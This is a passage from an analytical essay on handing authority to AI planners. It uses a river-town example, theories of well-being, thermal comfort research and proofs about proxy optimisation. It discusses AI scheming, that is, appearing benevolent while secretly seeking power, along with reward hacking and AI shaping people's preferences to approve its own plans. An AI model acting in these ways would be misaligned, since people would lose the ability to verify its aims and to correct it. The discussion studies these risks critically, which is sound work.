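Mowshowitz may well be right that no stable plan exists. But his argument works by elimination, so it favours a handover only if the handover would be safe and stable. That depends on the AI having the right aims, and people who can't verify those aims have no more reason to call a handover stable than to call Barak's plan stable. Barak's plan at least gives them a chance to notice a mistake. If neither works, the remaining option, as Mowshowitz says, is not to build such an AI.

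### Governing and doing tasks

On 25 November, a story by Mills (2026) in *Scoop* extended the dispute to Anthropic. She cites unnamed people familiar with internal discussions who say some of the company's employees have come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She also mentions an old Anthropic slide, made public during litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box." Mowshowitz, who dates the slide to 2023, doubts that it went through full corporate approval. A spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI not to undermine human oversight.

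Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes handing governance to AI but has mixed views on automating particular tasks. He thinks that letting AI drive cars or design cancer drugs could save many lives. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, adds that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. He wrote that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Anyone who holds that view rejects the first premise, at least for government.

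Not everyone believed Amodei. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people. Amodei, in turn, accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. By then, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta had spoken against a handover. A few days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on AI's capability relative to people. The three companies compete, so their leaders' statements are poor evidence of what they would do.

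The distinction is sound, and it matches the earlier one between choosing a goal and doing the work. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go. Defenders of AI authority often cite such cars. As Mills describes their reasoning, it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer. But a car's safety record is not evidence about who should choose the destination.

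Other tasks are much harder to separate from governing. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. Distributing an economy's resources settles which lives people can afford to lead, which is a large part of what governments argue about. AI research is also hard to separate, because whoever builds the next generation of AI influences its goals. Amodei accepts this and says people should supervise that work. We can therefore use his distinction to decide what the line should protect, but not where to draw it.

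### Can anyone check the AI's aims?

Teslo asks in passing how anyone could determine that an AI was benevolent, and the whole argument depends on the answer. An AI that wants people to flourish and one that merely wants to be trusted with power would both behave well while people were deciding whether to trust them. Redwood Research therefore holds that deferring to AIs is safe only if they are not scheming, which means secretly pursuing their own aims while appearing to cooperate.

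A long record of good behaviour is less reassuring here than for self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. A fleet can cover that distance, and engineers can learn from each crash. Nobody can hand over a society to an AI millions of times to see how often it goes wrong, and an AI with final authority would be in a situation unlike any that people had tested.

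People might eventually inspect an AI's aims directly instead of inferring them from behaviour. They would have to inspect each new generation, because the kind of deference Redwood Research describes includes letting AIs build their successors. If each generation independently had a 1% chance of acquiring the wrong aims, the chance that at least one of 50 generations did would be about 39%.

A simple calculation shows how sure people would need to be. Let p be the probability that the AI's aims are good. Let G be the gain from its plan if they are, L the loss if they aren't, and a the value of the agency that people give up either way. The plan is worth accepting if pG − (1 − p)L > a, which means that

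p > (L + a)/(G + L)

The values below are invented, but they reflect some real differences between the cases.

| | Cleaning the well | Moving the market | Handing over society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if the aims are good (G) | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Loss if they aren't (L) | 5 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Value of agency given up (a) | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Required probability of good aims | 6% | 75% | 99.1% |

In the last column, doubling the value of agency raises the required probability only to 99.2%, and doubling the gain lowers it only to 98.1%. Moderate disagreements about how much agency is worth therefore make little difference to the answer. But if people valued agency at 100 (the whole gain) or more, even certainty about the AI's aims would not justify a handover. For anyone who values it less, the answer depends mostly on whether people can verify the AI's aims with at least 99% confidence.

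Defenders of handover can raise the serious objection that the calculation treats human control as safe, when people with powerful technology might also destroy themselves. If there were a 10% chance of an equally large loss with people in charge, the required probability would fall from 99.1% to about 89%. Someone who thought people would almost certainly cause a disaster could rationally accept an AI with quite doubtful aims. Much of the disagreement between Alexander's supporters and his critics may depend on these two probabilities, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

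The well needs so little trust because residents can check the result without knowing anything about the AI's aims. They can send a sample to a laboratory in another town, and if the water is bad they can shut off the supply and dig somewhere else. An AI that secretly wanted power would still have to deliver clean water to pass the test. (It might also do something else to the pipes, so the residents would want an engineer of their own to look at them.)

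The residents have no such test for the street. Suppose the AI moves the market to the hall, and five years later most people say they prefer the new arrangement. The AI might have judged correctly what would be good for them. They might have got used to the quiet, as they would have got used to the noise. Or the AI might have chosen whatever was easiest to manage and persuaded them to prefer it. Even an honest AI could choose wrongly if it aimed at a measure that left out what the market did for people. To tell these cases apart, the residents would need an account of what makes a street good, and they disagreed about that before the AI arrived.

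## Can the conditions for human flourishing be specified?

Whether a street is good for people depends on what makes their lives go well. Most philosophical theories of well-being fall into three groups. Hedonists think well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists think it consists of getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think several goods, such as health, knowledge and friendship, improve a life for reasons beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy.

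Depending on the theory, an AI planner would try to make the river town's residents feel good, give them what they want, or supply whatever is on the list. Cleaning the polluted well would serve all three aims. The aims conflict when people feel fine in a bad situation or want something that seems bad for them.

### Pleasure and the experience machine

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, valued a pleasure by its intensity and duration. This comes close to a specification, because a planner could add up the pleasure each plan would produce, subtract the pain and choose the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* tests the idea by imagining a soul that must choose between eighty years of rich human life and the life of an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If the human life contains 100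 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains a hundredth of a unit, the oyster's total passes the human's after 800,000 years. Many people would still choose the human life. John Stuart Mill answered this kind of objection by saying that some pleasures are of higher quality, but a planner would then need to know what makes them higher, and couldn't learn that by adding up pleasantness.

The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which he described in 1974 and again in 1989. The machine can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and once inside they forget that they plugged in. In the later version they stay for life, and friendly aliens run machines for everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. Nozick thought we should refuse because we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them.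 If he is right, an AI that aimed only at pleasure would have the wrong goal. It would have no reason to prefer a working "quiet hours" switch to a dummy that pleased people equally.

In a 2014 survey by the philosopher Dan Weijers, 84% of participants refused to plug into the experience machine. But about a third of those who refused gave reasons the thought experiment rules out, such as fear of a malfunction, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Others may simply have preferred the life they already had. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by telling participants that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. Only 13% chose to leave when told that their real selves were in a maximum-security prison, compared with about half when told nothing about life outside. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, still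 sees the reversed case as evidence that status quo bias helps explain why people refuse to plug in.

Roger Crisp and Eden Lin avoid that bias by asking people to compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in a machine. Nobody is asked to switch lives, and the real life still seems better to most people. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that the real life also helps others, so people may be judging its moral worth rather than how good it is for the person living it.

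The machine therefore doesn't refute hedonism, but it creates a practical problem for a planner that hopes to settle the matter by asking people. If people's answers depend partly on where they already live, the same town might vote to stay wherever it already is, inside the machines or outside them.

### Getting what one wants

Economists have tended to favour desire theories, because choices give evidence of what people want while pleasure is hard to measure. These theories also explain why most people refuse the experience machine. Someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one. A planner also doesn't need its own view of the good life if it can ask residents for theirs.

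A planner that tries to satisfy people's desires still needs to know which desires to count. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for another dose every morning, with a free and endless supply. If every satisfied desire improves a life, people should become addicts. A planner can avoid that conclusion by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, since most people would rather not be addicts. But it would then give priority to the desire of an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what a cook or a gardener does, even though one of those lives might suit him better.

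The usual fix is to count what people would want if they were fully informed. But some informed desires may still look like a waste of a life. John Rawls imagines a brilliant mathematician whose main wish is to count blades of grass, though some philosophers accept that counting grass would be best for her.

Informed desires also raise a problem for an AI that acts before people are informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that giving people something they would want if informed, but don't want now, satisfies no actual desire. If the AI predicts that informed residents would love a market hall, building it at once wouldn't benefit them on this theory. The AI has to inform them first and see whether they come to want it. If the AI is very persuasive, it may be hard to tell whether it has informed them or given them a new desire.

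### Preferences that have adjusted

An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted to the options a person has. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave an example in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). In a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows there were usually worse off. A planner that relied on these answers would have sent its doctors to the widowers rather than the widows.

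The philosopher Martha Nussbaum concludes in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that a theory of justice needs a standard that does not depend on what people currently prefer. Otherwise, it will favour the status quo wherever unfair treatment has taught people to expect little.

Other philosophers warn that outsiders can misuse this idea. Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that a woman who accepts less than her share may be making a sensible bargain with people she depends on, and would take more if she safely could, so outsiders should talk to her before deciding that her preferences are distorted. Elizabeth Barnes objects in *The Minority Body* (2016) that people often dismiss disabled people's reports of good lives as mere adaptation, based solely on the assumption that disability must be bad.

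Barnes's objection matters to a planner because nearly all preferences, including a fondness for one's own language, adapt to something. The fact that residents have got used to a noisy street therefore doesn't show that they are wrong to like it. To show that, the planner would need an independent account of what is good for them, which is what it hoped to learn from their preferences.

### Ten capabilities or no fixed list

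Sen and Nussbaum both judge a society by its people's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do or be things they have reason to value. Resources are a poor substitute measure, because people need different amounts of them to do the same things. Somebody who uses a wheelchair may have the same income as her neighbours but be unable to get into the town hall. Nussbaum adds that this difficulty comes largely from the stairs, which the builders designed for people who can walk.

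Nussbaum lists ten capabilities:

1. Life of a normal length
2. Bodily health
3. Bodily integrity, including safety from assault
4. Senses, imagination and thought
5. Emotions, including attachments to others
6. Practical reason, meaning the ability to form and reflect on a plan of life
7. Affiliation with other people, and the basis for self-respect
8. Concern for other species
9. Play
10. Control over one's environment, both political and material

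Nussbaum thinks that a just society guarantees everyone at least a threshold level of all ten capabilities, so more of one can't make up for too little of another. She wants people to have these opportunities and to choose whether to use them. The Amish, for example, can support a right to vote even though they think it is wrong to take part in politics themselves, but compulsory voting would violate their beliefs. She also keeps the items general so that each country can work out the details, and she expects to revise them.

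In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), Sen refuses to endorse a "fixed and final" list of capabilities. He thinks that different purposes call for different capabilities, and that people should choose and weigh them through public discussion in each case. Nussbaum replies that somebody has to say which freedoms matter. A factory's freedom to pollute conflicts with its neighbours' freedom to breathe clean air, and a general call to promote freedom doesn't settle which should give way.

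For an AI planner, Nussbaum has the better argument about minimum standards. Residents shouldn't have to debate whether poisoning is bad before the AI treats it as bad. Sen's worry becomes more serious when an AI acts on the list, because a philosopher's mistake in a journal harms nobody until a government adopts it. Nussbaum expects citizens, legislatures and courts to interpret and correct her list, so an AI that applied it without them would be following only part of her proposal.

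Sen also separates a person's well-being from her agency, most fully in his Dewey Lectures of 1984. For him, agency includes her success in pursuing whatever aims she values, even those unrelated to her own life. A resident might spend a winter campaigning to save a marsh she will never visit. She loses sleep and quarrels with her neighbours, so her well-being falls, but she achieves something she cares about. If the AI had saved the marsh before she began, she would have got the result without losing sleep, but she wouldn't have brought it about herself. Sen thinks a person can reasonably care about both the result and her own part in achieving it.

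### Control that someone else provides

The tenth capability differs from most of the others. An AI can give residents clean water even if they had no part in supplying it, but it can't both guarantee an outcome and give residents control over that outcome. Suppose it guarantees that the market will stay on the main street. If the market will stay whatever residents decide, they have no control over it, even if every one of them wants it there. If it will stay only as long as they want it, the AI can't guarantee that it will stay.

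An AI could still provide much of what people need to control their town. It could explain the options, build whatever the residents chose and protect those who disagreed with the majority. But it can't make the decision for the residents, and if it keeps the power to overrule them whenever it disagrees, they control only the matters on which they and the AI agree.

Nussbaum asks that people be able to take part effectively in the political choices that govern their lives, hold property and seek work on equal terms. She doesn't require residents to decide everything, so an AI could run the sewers without violating these conditions. Her other capabilities also limit what a majority may do, so a vote for the market wouldn't be enough to justify it if it ruined the health of everyone who lived above it.

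Sen doubts that a list of capabilities can fully specify the conditions for human flourishing. *Human Rights and Capabilities* argues that the capability framework can't adequately account for freedoms that concern the process by which something happens. Suppose an AI moves a market to a hall without asking the residents, who would have voted for the move anyway. They have the same hall and the same chances to shop as they would have had after a vote, but they had no say in the decision.

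### A good setting instead of a self-designed life

In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Haybron challenges the common belief that people do best when they have the most freedom to shape their own lives. He cites psychological evidence that people often misjudge how they feel, make poor predictions about what will make them happy, and choose badly even when they know better. He thinks happiness may depend less on how well people plan their lives than on whether they live in a setting that suits human beings. For example, a child whose friends live within walking distance gets company and exercise without deciding to pursue either.

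In National Geographic's *Happiness and wealth aren't enough*, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele also questions the Western belief that complete autonomy helps people flourish. He thinks people need one another more.

Haybron's argument is a reason to worry about leaving residents to plan their surroundings from scratch without help. It supports an AI planner less than it may seem to, because if people misjudge how they feel, a planner that learns from their reports will inherit some of the error. A good setting may also give people some control over it, as the experiments with office plants suggest. Haybron's claim is mainly about individuals designing their own lives, so a town's residents could accept it and still decide together what sort of setting to keep.

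### Measuring how well people live

The Global Flourishing Study, which published its first main results in April 2025, is among the largest attempts to measure how well people live. It questioned some 207,000 people in 22 countries and Hong Kong, which together hold between half and two thirds of the world's population, according to Deseret News (2025). The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health notes that the sample in each country was nationally representative. The study covers six domains:

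- how happy people are, and how satisfied with their lives
- health of body and mind
- whether life has meaning and a purpose
- moral character
- relationships with other people
- money and material security

Countries that do well in one domain can do badly in another. People in richer countries tend to rate their lives more highly overall and feel more secure about money, but to report less meaning and purpose, according to Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, which VanderWeele directs. Indonesia had the highest average score across domains and Japan the lowest, though Japan is much richer and its people live longer.

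These comparisons are hard to interpret. With so few countries, many differences besides income could explain the link with meaning. The answers are also self-ratings, and a modest Japanese respondent may give herself a 6 for a life that an Indonesian would call an 8. The Bengal widows show how far people's reports can differ from their actual condition. But an AI couldn't simply replace reports with medical records and bank statements, because those contain almost nothing about meaning.

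### Weights

Even perfect measurements wouldn't show how much each domain should count. The river town might score its two plans for the market like this, from 0 to 10:

| | Health | Money | Relationships | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the market to a hall | 8 | 7 | 5 | 6.67 |
| Keep it on the street | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6.67 |

The plans tie if all three domains are weighted equally. If relationships get half the weight and the other two domains share the rest, the street scores 7 and the hall 6.25. If relationships get a fifth, the hall scores 7 and the street 6.4.

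Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the result depends on how the planner divides the list. If it splits health into physical and mental health and gives each plan its old health score for both, the hall wins by 7 to 6.5. The plans haven't changed, but health now counts twice. A planner also needs weights for different people, since the residents who sleep better under one plan may not be the ones who lose their friends.

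Nussbaum's thresholds remove some of these trade-offs. If living above the market made people ill, no amount of friendship on the street below would make up for it. But her list doesn't rank plans that keep everyone above the thresholds. Sen accepts that rankings may be incomplete. If one plan is better on every set of weights that people find reasonable, the town can choose it without agreeing on the exact weights. Cleaning the well easily passes that test, but moving the market doesn't, so the town needs some way other than a better calculation to decide about the market.

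### The right temperature for a room

Indoor temperature should be one of the easiest conditions to specify, because human bodies work much the same way everywhere, thermometers are cheap, and engineers have studied the question for decades.

The Danish engineer Povl Ole Fanger produced the standard formula around 1970, using experiments in climate chambers with 1,396 people, mostly students. It takes six inputs: air temperature, radiant heat, humidity, air speed, clothing and activity. From these it estimates how far the heat a body produces differs from the heat it loses, and predicts the average vote, V, of a group on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). A second formula estimates the percentage of people who will be dissatisfied:

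100 − 95e^(−0.03353V⁴ − 0.2179V²)

At V = 0 this gives 5%, so even the ideal room leaves one person in twenty dissatisfied. At V = ±0.85 it gives about 20%. The same room, clothing and activity produce the same prediction in Oslo and Bangkok.

In *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV*, Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues (2019) compared Fanger's formula with 56,771 votes from people in real buildings on how warm or cool they felt. The formula predicted an individual's vote correctly only 34% of the time. About 41% of the votes were "neutral", so always guessing "neutral" would have been right more often. Fanger meant the formula for groups, but it exaggerated their reactions too. When it predicted "hot" or "cold", people on average felt only slightly warm or slightly cool.

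Richard de Dear and Gail Brager developed an alternative that allows for adaptation. De Dear and Brager (2002), in *Thermal comfort in naturally ventilated buildings*, analysed about 21,000 sets of observations from 160 office buildings on four continents. In buildings that people cooled by opening windows, the most comfortable indoor temperature rose with the average temperature outside:

comfort temperature = 0.31 × mean outdoor temperature + 17.8

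In a month that averages 25 °C outdoors, the comfort temperature is 0.31 × 25 + 17.8 = 25.55 °C. At least 80% of people should find the room acceptable within 3.5 °C of that, or from about 22 to 29 °C. In a month that averages 12 °C, the comfort temperature falls to about 21.5 °C.

De Dear and Brager inferred the 80% figure from votes on how warm people felt, because too few studies had asked people whether they found the temperature acceptable. They relied on Fanger's own link between average votes and dissatisfaction, which came from the laboratory.

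Fanger's formula predicted comfort temperatures well in the air-conditioned buildings. In the buildings with openable windows, comfort temperatures shifted with the climate, and changes in clothing and air speed explained only about half of that shift. De Dear and Brager think expectation probably explains the rest. People who spend all year in steady, cool air become critical of small changes, while those who open windows get used to variation and tolerate more of it.

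Fanger and Jørn Toftum suggested instead that researchers had overestimated how hard people in hot climates work, and so how much heat their bodies produce. De Dear and Brager reply that this would require an error of about 20%, twice what Fanger and Toftum proposed, and that office workers in cool places would have to work much harder at the same tasks. Their reply is convincing, but they don't measure expectation directly. They use it to explain what remains after they account for clothing and air speed.

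*Operable windows, personal control and occupant comfort* offers a closer test of whether control matters. It studied one naturally ventilated building where some people had more control over the windows than others, and collected over 1,000 survey responses in each of two seasons. People with different degrees of control responded differently to the same thermal conditions, even when their clothing and activity were similar. If that result holds generally, a planner can't assume that a comfort range measured in buildings with openable windows will still apply once the windows are sealed. The committee that wrote the American standard seems to have recognized this problem, because it limited the adaptive formula to spaces without air conditioning where people can easily open the windows.

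*Nudging the Adaptive Thermal Comfort Model* (Parkinson, de Dear and Brager, 2020) later tested the formula on 60,321 records and largely confirmed it for such buildings. The new slope was 0.28 and the constant 19.7, which gives 26.7 °C for the 25 °C month, about a degree warmer than before. In similar weather, people in Asian buildings were comfortable at temperatures one or two degrees higher than people in Western buildings were.

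The same study found an even closer link with indoor temperature. Whether or not a building had air conditioning, the temperature its occupants called neutral was nearly the same as its average indoor temperature (R² of 0.96 to 0.98). This may be partly because people adjust their buildings until they feel comfortable. But if people also adjust to their buildings, as Parkinson and colleagues believe, a planner that sets every room to 22 °C will partly create the preference that later seems to justify that setting.

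Adaptation has limits, however. When the average outdoor temperature was above 23 °C, many of the buildings in the 2002 analysis reached about 30 °C indoors, and their occupants mostly felt too warm. These occupants came from several countries, including Pakistan, Greece and Singapore, so one culture's habits can't explain the discomfort.

An AI could try to learn each person's preferences instead of relying on averages, but that takes a lot of data. Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models*, report that a reliable personal model needs 60 to 200 answers from each person. Earlier researchers had claimed to avoid needing so many by grouping people with similar personalities or similar past answers. Hirsch and colleagues tested this on 20 people from the original research and 72 new ones, and found that grouping predicted no better than always guessing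 the most common answer. Their data contained few cases of people wanting a change, so a better experiment might still find useful groups.

A shared room also needs one temperature for people who want different ones. *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* (2025) tested three ways of combining predictions for a group. On average, none made more than 70% of people feel exactly neutral, though all three brought over 86.5% within one step of neutral. Whether that counts as success depends on which of these the planner wanted. A small fan on each desk could let people settle some of the remaining differences themselves.

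### What a planner could write down

Thresholds for harm are the easiest part to specify. The World Health Organization's 2018 housing guidelines propose 18 °C as a safe indoor minimum for most people in temperate or colder countries. For heat, researchers use the wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity. Sherwood and Huber argued in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (2010) that nobody can survive long above a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, because the body can no longer shed heat. In 2022, Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues found that the young, healthy people they tested began to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C in humid conditions. A limit set four degrees too high could kill people, so an AI would have to keep checking it. But researchers could correct the error by measuring body temperature, without first agreeing on what makes a life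 good.

A comfort range is harder to specify because it depends on the climate, what people are used to, and whether they can open a window. A planner can set a reasonable starting range for the town's school, measure whether it suits the people inside, and let them change it. But it can't assume that human nature fixes the range and that it will still hold after the planner rebuilds the school.

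Ways of life are much harder still to specify. Suppose the AI could keep every home in the river town at the temperature its occupants liked. On hot evenings, more people might stay indoors with the windows shut, and fewer might sit on the main street. Some residents would be glad to sleep better, and others would miss the company. No comfort formula can determine which kind of summer the town should have, and after a few years most people would probably call the temperature neutral in either one.

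## What goes wrong when an AI optimizes an incomplete or shifting target?

An AI planner could start work on a town before anyone had fully specified what makes it good to live in. It would have to rely on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as readings of air quality and noise. Proxies often work well until somebody optimizes them. For example, if teachers' pay depends on test scores, teachers may teach to the test, which makes the scores a worse measure of what pupils know. Researchers call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

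An AI that optimizes an incomplete proxy can use up something the proxy leaves out. Its plan can also change what people value, so they come to approve of a plan they would once have rejected.

### Twelve units for a town

Suppose the river town can divide twelve units of money and effort among clean air, quiet and street life. At the start, air and quiet get one unit each and street life gets four, so six units are unused. Let welfare be the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, so each extra unit of a good helps less than the one before. The AI counts only air and quiet.

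| Air | Quiet | Street life | Welfare | The AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.16 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.95 | 5.95 | 0.1 | 1.26 | 3.57 |

If the AI spends the unused units first, it reaches four units of everything, which is the best the town can do. But the AI can still raise its score, so it begins to take units from the street. The last step in the table raises the score by only 0.16 and lowers welfare by 2.15, which leaves the town slightly worse off than before the AI arrived. Because the score rises at every step, it can't be used to detect when welfare begins to fall.

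### The theorem behind the example

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a person always prefers more of each of several features of the world, but resources are limited. A robot improves an objective that includes only some of these features as far as it can. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could convert what remained into a little more of a feature in its objective. That may be harmless if the lowest level is tolerable.

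Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes welfare below any given level. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of welfare u, the set of feasible states with welfare of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) The second is that an omitted feature can fall low enough, and a lower welfare level may require it to be able to fall further. If the compactness condition fails, a robot could optimize some incomplete proxy forever while welfare kept returning to an acceptable level.

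To explain why optimization helps before it harms, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the welfare gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. In the town, a good's sensitivity is one divided by its amount. At the start, sensitivity is 1 for air and quiet but 0.25 for street life, so the AI is right to work on air and quiet. When each good has four units, all three sensitivities are equal. When street life falls to 0.1 units, its sensitivity is 10, compared with about 0.17 for air. Leaving street life out of the AI's target did no harm while the town had plenty of it, but became harmful as the AI made it scarce.

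The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and community well-being. The squares of these four amounts can add up to at most 100. With 5 of each, the total value is 20. If no amount can fall below zero, a recommender that maximizes only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

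The theorem also assumes that the person can change the world only through the robot. That fits a town where the AI's machines do everything and nobody can override them. If residents could carry the stalls back to the main street themselves, they could stop the decline.

### Goods that cannot be traded

If welfare is the sum of square roots instead of logarithms, the town starts at 4 and could reach 6 with four units of each good. An AI that cuts street life to zero and gives six units each to air and quiet raises welfare to 4.90. That is well below the best plan but better than the start, even though the AI left out the same good.

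The two versions differ when street life nears zero. With square roots, street life contributes 2 to welfare at the start, and enough air and quiet can make up for losing all of it. With logarithms, welfare falls without limit as street life approaches zero, and twelve units cannot provide enough air and quiet to compensate. Residents might still accept somewhat less street life in return for cleaner air, but losing all of it would leave them worse off.

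The danger of an omission depends on whether other goods can replace what the AI left out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point, that incompleteness alone doesn't make a specification unsafe. Nobody knows how well other goods can replace street life, and the answer probably differs between residents. A teenager with friends elsewhere may get by without the market, but the widower who buys one onion a day may have nothing to replace it.

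One remedy is to set a minimum, like Nussbaum's thresholds. If street life can't fall below two units, the AI in the logarithmic town stops at a welfare of 3.91. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for a stronger protection, a non-Archimedean utility, in which no amount of one good can make up for any loss of another. That may suit protection from poisoning, but it is too strict for street life, because the town could never give up a single market morning for any amount of clean air. Both remedies require somebody to think of street life before the AI starts.

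### How general is the problem?

An AI that gives street life no weight is an extreme case. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an AI that partly shares people's goals. If people give a good the weight w and the AI's evaluation gives it r, the AI gives it the weight λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it and (1 − λ)w if it doesn't, where λ is the evaluation's share of influence on the AI. They prove that such an AI puts too little effort into what the evaluation misses, however small that part is. The proof extends a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about employees who neglect tasks that are hard to measure.

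In the square-root town, with λ = 0.5 and all other weights equal to 1, the AI gives 5.33 units each to air and quiet and 1.33 to the street. Welfare rises from 4 to 5.77, out of a possible 6. Wang and Huang are right that some distortion is inevitable under their assumptions, but it may reduce welfare very little.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem will grow as AI systems get more tools, because tools interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so the number of things to check can grow much faster than the budget for checking. An AI that runs the town's sluices, buses and street lights could do each job well and still flood the only road the night buses use. How fast the problem grows depends on how many pairs interact, and Wang and Huang assume that at least a fixed fraction do.

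A proxy that leaves nothing out can still contain errors. An AI that picks the highest-scoring of a million plans favors both good plans and plans it has overrated. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that as the proxy improves, the goal can keep improving or get worse, depending on the case. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) links the bad cases to heavy-tailed errors, meaning that huge errors are fairly common compared with huge real benefits. As the tail gets heavier, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful. A forecast of water quality probably has modest errors, but a forecast of how a new street will affect friendships could be badly wrong.

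Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information people would have to give a very capable AI to make a fixed objective safe. The objective scores only outcomes, and people set it before the AI learns about its environment. Their lower bound on this information is the product of a quantity that grows with the information needed to identify a safe outcome and 1/p, where p is the greatest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable AI could bring about any particular outcome. If p is small, the objective must rank a great many outcomes correctly, because the AI will be unable to bring about most of them.

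Marklund and colleagues conclude that the requirement is prohibitive, but their conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose pursuing an arbitrary goal is worth about 0.01 on a scale up to 1, people need at least 0.5, and p is one in a million. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. In their example of an AI that writes software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The basic theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but people who have seen one market fail learn something about the next. An extended version lets the AI generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would usually stay large. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the bound for a real town.

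### When the new residents approve

Now suppose that living with a nearly empty street for several years lowers the weight residents give street life to 0.2, while the weight they give air and quiet stays at 1. This is an adaptive preference caused by the AI's own plan.

| | Residents before | Residents after |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's plan (5.95, 5.95, 0.1) | 1.26 | 3.11 |
| The balanced plan (4, 4, 4) | 4.16 | 3.05 |

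The old residents would have rejected the AI's plan by a wide margin, but the new ones narrowly prefer it. The plan would look successful in a survey taken after the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the general problem that an AI can help produce the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. This can happen without the AI intending it, as in the example, where the AI was only trying to improve air quality and reduce noise.

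The AI can't solve this by holding everyone to their old preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that this could prevent the experiences through which people's values often change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, and argues that telling them apart requires knowing what caused them. The town's survey can't show the cause, so a weight of 0.2 could mean that people tried both kinds of street and came to prefer the quiet one, or that the younger residents have never seen a market.

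### Whose preferences should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight standards an AI could use when people's preferences change. In their model, a person's state of mind determines how she scores the AI's actions, and those actions can change her state of mind.

| Standard | Preferences that judge the plan | What it permits |
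|---|---|---|
| Initial | Those people had at the start | Keeping people as they were, or pushing them towards an ambition they will regret |
| Final | Those people end up with | Any influence that makes people score the result highly |
| Real-time | Those people have at each moment | Making people unhappy now so that they become easier to please |
| Natural shifts | Those people would have had without the AI | Changing people if those preferences favour it |
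| Constrained real-time | Those people have at each moment | Only plans that leave preferences to develop as they would have without the AI |
| Myopic | Current ones, for the next step only | Quick influence whose costs come later, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Whatever that set favours, including changing people's other preferences |
| Unambiguous improvement | All those people could come to have | Only plans that none of those preferences rank below doing nothing |

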